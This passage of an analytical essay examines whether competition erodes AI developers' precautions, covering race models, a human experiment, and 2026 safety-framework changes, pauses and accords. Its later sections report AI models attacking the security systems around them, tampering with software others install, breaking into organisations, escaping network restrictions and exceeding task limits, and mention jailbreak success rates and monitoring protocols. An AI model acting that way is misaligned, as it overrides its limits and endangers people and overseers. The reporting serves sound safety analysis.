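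For these reasons, even a company without rivals might take too little care. Askell and colleagues assume here that companies care only about money. They do not believe this, but assume it to study a bad case, and they point out that employees at technology companies have shown that they care how people use the companies' products.

### Precaution as a collective action problem

Competition gives a company another reason to take less care, because a rival can get ahead while the company is testing its product. If one company shortens its tests, the others fall behind unless they shorten theirs too. They may all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. This is a race to the bottom, and it is a collective action problem if the companies would have preferred to remain careful.

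A collective action problem among companies can benefit everyone else. In a price war, each seller would prefer that all of them kept prices high, but buyers benefit from the lower prices. Competition law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing not to undercut each other. But when companies cut safety, the public shares the loss. Companies that agree on a minimum standard of care can still compete on everything else.

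Whether a company will be careful depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose its payoffs are as follows:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | *a* = 3 | *b* = 0 |
| Company cuts corners | *c* = 4 | *d* = 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, the company does better by being careful when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

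With these payoffs it never does, because cutting corners is worth one unit more whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore cut corners and get 1, when they could have had 3. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, one for each term in the inequality:

- high trust, meaning that each company thinks the other will probably be careful (a higher *p*)
- a shared upside, meaning that both gain a lot if both are careful (a higher *a*)
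- low exposure, meaning that a careful company loses little if its rival is careless (a higher *b*)
- low advantage, meaning that a careless company gains little from its rival's care (a lower *c*)
- a shared downside, meaning that both lose a lot if both are careless (a lower *d*).

Suppose new liability rules reduce *c* from 4 to 2. The company then does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. The problem remains, but the company's choice now depends on how much it trusts its rival. That trust can grow or collapse, because a company that sees its rival becoming suspicious has reason to become suspicious too. Companies that expect to deal with each other for years can also punish carelessness later, so a calculation about a single decision probably exaggerates how hard it is for them to cooperate.

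Evidence from other industries is somewhat encouraging. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make these companies bear more of the cost of failure. Industries have also tried to police themselves, with mixed results. The US nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, perhaps because a government regulator backs it and can impose penalties.

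The argument also depends on how much a developer gains by being first. An early lead can bring patents, loyal customers, and first choice of scarce researchers and hardware. But a company that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes, and wait until the rules are clear. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that some research has found these advantages often outweigh those of being first, and that the first-mover advantage in AI may be weak or absent. They present their argument as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios.

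Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones. This could weaken or strengthen the case that competition reduces precaution. Being first is worth less if rivals catch up within months, but the leader also has less time for testing before it loses its place.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the race to the bottom. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

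A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who succeeds when *e* is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The range *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would by moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. If *µ* is 4, dropping them gains the team only a quarter as much as that move would.

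The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, *es*. The expected gain is *εes*/*µ*.
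3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its system is now more dangerous by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take every precaution if *µ* is at least *en*. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). When *e* and *µ* both equal 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

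If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, more capable teams can afford more care. A team is the most capable with probability (*x*/*µ*)ⁿ⁻¹. The same balance of gain and loss now gives *es*(*n* − 1)/(1 − *s*′) = *x*, where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. The most capable of *n* teams has an average capability of *µn*/(*n* + 1). Putting this in place of *x* gives the winner's average safety, as long as no team reaches the maximum.

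If all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the best team's lead over the second, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then expect to get about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is not worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. For example, if enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows the leader a safety of 0.6.

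With *µ* equal to 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and greater enmity both increase the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams but about 1.3% for five.

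The surprising result is that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that might be far ahead or far behind has less reason to take risks. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones know they need to take risks to win. Once they also know everyone else's, a leader with a close rival has to cut back on safety to stay ahead.

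Competition can also be dangerous when there is almost no enmity between teams. When each of two teams knows only its own capability and *µ* is 1, the risk falls towards 33% as enmity approaches zero. A capable team that took more care would probably lose to a weaker team that took less, so it takes fewer precautions partly to stop the less careful team from winning. Some people use the same reasoning to argue that careful developers should race.

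### What the model leaves out

These percentages follow from chosen values of *e*, *µ* and *n*. They are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *e* or *µ* for real developers. The model also assumes that a careless winner may cause a disaster that is equally bad for every team, so it gives people who doubt that AI is so dangerous no reason to change their minds.

Armstrong and colleagues mention several refinements they left out, such as uncertain information about capability, enmity that varies between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. The model also has no customers, courts or regulators, which help keep drug companies careful. In the model, each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit, although in practice some safety work makes a product more useful. The race also has a single finish line, while real developers may compete indefinitely to stay ahead.

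Two other assumptions affect the result about information. The team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop both assumptions in a model of two rival states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

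e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. The earlier model is the limit in which *m* is infinite.

In this version, learning about a rival can make the race more or less dangerous. Two states that discover they are far apart may feel less pressure to cut corners, while two that discover they are close may feel more. When enmity is high and the race is very decisive, the second effect is larger, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains little even against a close rival, so public knowledge is safer. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, the switch happens when *m* is 6. Total ignorance is still at least as safe as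 private knowledge, which preserves part of the earlier finding.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. A high *m*, meaning a more decisive race, is associated with technologies that improve on existing ones by known steps, and a low *m* with those that need a lucky idea. In Pachocki's account of AI progress, gains from computing power suggest a decisive race, but surprising training results suggest a less decisive one.

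When the loser can also cause a disaster, both states take less care, because neither can make the world safe alone. Suppose neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, enmity is 0.9, and the two states' precautions count equally. If the states were already taking less than full precautions when only the winner's counted, their level of safety falls to 55% of what it was then. This matters for AI because a developer in second place may still deploy its system.

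The revised result also affects policy. Askell and colleagues want companies to be more open so that they can trust each other, while the earlier model gives some reason for secrecy. Openness and secrecy are partly compatible, because a company can let outsiders check its precautions without revealing how close it is to its next advance. But some of the disclosure rules that Casper and colleagues propose, such as registering the most advanced systems, could also reveal capability.

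Economists have since added limited resources to this kind of model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms divide a fixed budget between speed and safety. They find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a disaster more likely if one of them succeeds. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Racing can make sense for each firm because a firm that stays out still faces the danger from its rivals' systems and gives up any chance of the prize.

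### An experiment with people

Models show what ideally rational competitors would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed real people in an online game. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 units more per round, whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

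The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. A winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

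The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance: that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players in both the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

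Players could have taken the danger into account and still made unsafe choices. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who are always safe get 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe expect 61 units each if the maximum risk is 10%, but 27 if it is 60% and only 7 if it is 90%. However, a player who makes a single unsafe choice against an always-safe rival wins the whole prize with little risk, and expects about 99 units even in the 90% group. Players in the two riskier groups therefore had good reason to be slightly less careful than their rivals, although both players would lose heavily if neither took any care.

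Fernández Domingos and Han also found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In their main regressions, which covered 2,888 choices by 338 participants, the coefficient was about 0.6 for players who had just played safe themselves and were in an average position in the race. This means that their odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

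The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was significant in only one of the two full regressions. Simpler regressions found no significant effect of position, and their estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. This may be because players who often choose unsafe development get ahead by doing so, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the effect of their habits.

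These findings came from exploratory analysis, so other researchers need to test them on new data. The opponent's effect fits the race to the bottom that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team reduces its safety in response to the other teams. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made them less careful than they would have been alone.

The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas the main worry in the case for a proactive approach is developers who endanger other people. A selfish player would take even less care if a stranger bore the loss, but many people might take more because they would feel guilty about harming someone. An experiment could test this by making a third participant pay for the setback, but the result might still not apply to companies, which have boards, lawyers and far more at stake than £2.

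### How talk of a race can create one

If people respond to what they think their rivals are doing, a false belief can start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a Cold War example. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to convince the United States that it had already lost. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build long-range missiles. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

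Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, worry that describing AI development as a race could have a similar effect. They distinguish the risks of this description from the risks of an actual race, though both could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They ask how researchers should respond, and look for other descriptions that would encourage collaboration.

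The payoffs in the earlier example show how talk of a race could reduce precaution. After the change in liability law, a company is careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. Suppose it puts the chance at 60%, but a politician's speech about the race lowers its estimate to 40%. The company now cuts corners, although nothing has changed except its opinion of its rival. The rival notices, loses trust in turn, and cuts corners too, which an observer might take as evidence that the politician was right.

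Chatham House (2023) warns that states that see themselves in a race may ignore some ethical principles when an advantage seems urgent enough, or may come to value those principles only as a way to get ahead. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a collection of essays from Cambridge University think the idea of an arms race has power mainly because it can become self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

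People who warn about advanced AI face a difficulty, because a system powerful enough to endanger everyone also sounds like a valuable prize. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticised, which AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces in part, argues that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, and that this helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

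There is little evidence of how large these effects are. The missile case shows that a mistaken belief can intensify a race, but the two countries were already enemies. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also accept that talk of an AI race reflects real changes, including competition for a small number of talented researchers and China's announced aim of leading the world in AI. Avoiding the word "race" would not remove these pressures, but people can describe them without exaggerating how close a rival is or implying that only one side can benefit.

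### Whether the careful should race to stay ahead

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from competition, arguing that if a less careful rival will build a dangerous system anyway, the best precaution is for a more careful developer to build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case about the United States and China in 2024. *Against racing to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage in which he wrote that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also called hopes for an international treaty on safety "fanciful", according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong.

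A simple calculation shows when he could be right. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and its rival's has a 40% chance. If the careful developer keeps all its precautions, it has a 60% chance of finishing first, and the overall risk of disaster is 22%. Racing could raise its chance of finishing first to 90%, but would make its system more dangerous. The overall risk still falls as long as that system's chance of causing a disaster stays below 20%. At 15%, for example, the overall risk is 17.5%.

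This assumes that the rival does not respond. Suppose the rival cuts its precautions until it again has a 40% chance of winning, and its chance of causing a disaster rises to 70%. The overall risk is then 37%, much higher than if the careful developer had never raced. Armstrong and colleagues' model and the pattern of copying in the experiment both suggest that rivals do respond.

A better argument for racing is that a lead gives a developer time to be careful. In the model, when everyone knows everyone's capability and enmity is 0.5, a leader can take full precautions once its lead reaches 0.5. A developer could therefore race early, build up a lead, and use it to take precautions before its systems become dangerous. This works only if the developer recognises when to slow down and does so. A large lead may also make the rival desperate. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Safety Not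 Guaranteed* found that a wider gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. In that study, a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology if the rivalry is only moderate or the state is not very capable. Aschenbrenner's description of the race implies very high enmity.

In the payoffs used earlier, each company does better by cutting corners even when it expects its rival to do the same, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong post rejects this description of the AI race, as its title indicates, and there is good reason to do so if the danger is great enough. Suppose *d*, the payoff when both are careless, is −1. A company that is sure its rival will race now does better by staying careful, because it gets 0 instead of −1, so "they will build it anyway" is no longer a selfish reason to join in. But a company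 that expects its rival to give way still does better by racing, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's interest, because international cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, would provide most of the benefits at much lower risk. This is plausible if states can check that others are keeping an agreement. If they cannot, a state that keeps its promise could lose a great deal to one that breaks it, which is the exposure problem Askell and colleagues describe.

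The argument for staying ahead also depends on judging the rival correctly. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Two developers can each believe that they are the careful one and conclude that they ought to race. Outsiders have no reason to accept this reasoning from a developer unless it can show that its precautions are better than its rival's and say in advance how large a lead it needs and when it will slow down.

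## What developers promised, and what happened to the promises

Some developers have published promises about when they would slow down, in safety frameworks such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These frameworks are the only setting where a proactive approach has become company policy, and a company that follows its policy can lose time and money that its rivals do not.

### How a safety framework works

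A framework combines four things:

1. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping people with little training to make a biological weapon.
2. A test measures whether the model has that ability.
3. A required safeguard reduces the danger, for example by making the model harder to steal.
4. A rule settles what the company does if the model reaches the threshold before the safeguard is ready.

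Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this an "if-then" structure in *UK AI Safety Summit*. It took the idea from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and in September 2023 became the first major AI company to publish such a policy.

The if-then form eases the evidence dilemma because a company pays for the most expensive safeguards only if a model gains the dangerous ability. Even people who doubt that AI will ever help anyone build a biological weapon can accept the rule, because they expect it never to apply.

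Version 1.0 of Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on US government standards for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program belonged to level 1, and the company's own models at the time to level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left level 4 undefined but promised to write the tests for it before training a level 3 model.

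Models improve during training, so a company that tests too rarely could build a dangerous model without noticing. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It also aimed to design tests that would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the trigger at one test would reach at most four sixths of the dangerous level by the next, so the company would be warned before the model became dangerous.

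The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on knowing where the danger begins. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, because it could not predict it with confidence using its methods.

If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. It could resume if the test proved too cautious. Otherwise it would wait for the safeguards, and if the model had already passed the threshold, it would lock away the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. When it announced the policy, Anthropic compared these checks with the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product, and hoped that rivals would copy the policy in a "race to the top".

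### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level for hacking. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, all without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

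On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. Without waiting to be sure, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but the model might have seen some of the answers in training, which worried OpenAI, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected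 browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The safeguards had to deal with both malicious users and the model itself. In tests with prompts designed to bypass its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Refusals alone would not be enough, because if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore added programs to detect misuse and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

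OpenAI tested whether its models would misbehave without a malicious user by giving them very hard tasks and leaving the surrounding security systems open to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that comes closest to behaving as its developers intend.

The UK AI Security Institute later got a less reassuring result when it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's misuse filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra tampered with software that other people would install, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results could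 be right, but a model that passes its developer's test may still fail another.

OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, 27 days after its warning, and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The framework worked as its designers intended in one respect, because a test identified the risk before Astra had done any known harm, and OpenAI responded by delaying the model and strengthening its safeguards before release. But OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard with no numerical limit.

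The threshold is also open to interpretation. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the models that broke into Hugging Face in July might already have reached the Critical level. OpenAI rated one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. The definition doesn't specify what counts as a "hardened" target or how many systems are "many", and whether the experts are right depends on both.

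### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

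The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay its most capable models only in certain situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
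| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor that takes less care | No promise to delay |

The last row matters most in a race, because it covers the situation in which a company is most tempted to cut its precautions. The rules could also fail when everyone means well. Suppose two companies adopt them, and each would pause if it knew the other had strong safeguards. If neither can get strong evidence of the other's safeguards, neither has promised to stop, and both may carry on.

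In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. It said that its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic also blamed slow government action and said that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It quoted a RAND report describing security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

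These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. A company that can't tell from its tests whether its model is dangerous could treat the doubt as a reason to stop, and Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases. The worry about competitors explains why it no longer promises to stop when it cannot build those safeguards.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had considered something close to this argument in 2023 and rejected it. To avoid a race to the bottom, it wrote in a footnote to version 1.0 of its policy that if other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy did allow an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading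 recklessly towards catastrophe, but this is much narrower than an exception for a commercial rival pulling ahead.

Some critics took the change as proof that voluntary promises are worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, according to a comment thread under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. The post concedes that people could easily have thought the promise was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong version of that post quoted an earlier account of such commitments, in which developers would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read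 that as depending on whether others delayed too.

The defence is right that Anthropic always had the power to change its policy, since its board could do so after consulting a separate trust. But that power made the old pledge weaker, because a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company most wants to revise the promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, points out that the company did not lower any safeguard it already had. The rewritten policy removed the pledge, but it gives outsiders more information about Anthropic's present conduct by requiring the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

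A company can also weaken a framework by moving a threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set one at models that could significantly help expert-backed teams develop new biological or chemical weapons. The July 2026 edition sets it at models that could take the place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic says it revised the definition to match the threat more closely. That may be true, but the new threshold looks harder to reach, and the stricter measures apply only once a model reaches it.

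### Pauses, letters and promises from July to September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company stopped research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then reapproved them one by one. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

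OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and expand its monitoring. Automated monitors now examine what a model is doing and alert staff to serious problems. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used by the activity it monitors.

Anthropic stopped some work too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

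OpenAI paused again after an agent got past its network restrictions on 20 September. The new pause covered training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, except for work it had exempted. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The day after that report, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests.

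While companies were slowing some of their own work, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. Nolan lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Pachocki among the signatories. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" progress, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which reproduces most of the text. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, but its own statement, which Mowshowitz also reproduces, placed the need to slow down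 "at some point in the future".

In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on developers to work together, and said that coordinated efforts to slow frontier development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The employees had asked the government to make a slowdown possible, while these lawmakers asked the companies to arrange one. Both requests are reasonable, because the companies would have to agree on a slowdown and someone else would have to check that they kept to it. However, each side could also wait for the other to act first.

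Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised to do the same. This proposal probably did not have to wait for wider agreement because a company can admit evaluators without falling far behind its competitors.

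OpenAI wants to require safety documentation for some training runs in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under an ordinary threshold, a company may continue unless a test reveals danger. A safety case shifts the burden of proof by requiring the company to show that the danger is acceptably low before it continues. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. Anthropic admits that companies may disagree about what makes an argument good, and thinks third parties should eventually judge. It also warns that advanced models might manipulate the evidence for such an argument.

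On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

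These steps differ in whether anyone acted before harm occurred:

| Step | Kind | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra and limits its release | Action before harm | It used lessons from the July break-in |
| OpenAI pauses training in July and August | Mainly a reaction to an incident | The warning signs from Astra also contributed |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training | Reaction to an incident | It covered only some training |
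| OpenAI pauses again in September | Reaction to an incident | It aims to prevent worse incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Action before harm | The news came days after the second pause |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Request that others act too | It asks for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Mostly a request that others act too | Anthropic accepts outside evaluators on its own |
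| Safety cases before training | Proposed action before harm | The developer writes the argument |
| White House accord | Promised action before harm | It has no legal force |

The broadest pauses in training all followed incidents. When companies acted before harm, they mostly restricted a single model that had done badly or too well in a test. This is roughly what a framework should produce, since it requires a company to stop for a particular danger. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, before any review for public release could have caught it. OpenAI has since said it needs a broader approach than its current framework.

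### Opposition to a coordinated slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had held back one of its own models over safety and security (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If companies already delay products that worry them, a general slowdown would also delay products that raise no concerns. His example is fair evidence that one company can delay one launch. It is weaker evidence that companies would wait if a danger took years to resolve, because a company that waited that long might lose its place in the market.

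Trump opposed any slowdown. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that he had also ruled out "putting on brakes". Nolan describes a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage, and reports that some experts would address this concern with an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, in which both sides accept limits and check each other. Trump's position is consistent with signing the accord, because a company can hire an auditor and set up a board committee without slowing down.

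### Whether competition supplied enough precaution

Premise 4 is that competition between developers will not by itself produce enough precaution. Anthropic's change of policy is some evidence that fear of competition can weaken a promise. A company that worries about catastrophe withdrew a promise and named competition as the reason, though a company has an interest in blaming its rivals for a decision that suits it. The change doesn't show how much danger competition added, because Anthropic was responding to a situation it only expected and kept its existing safeguards.

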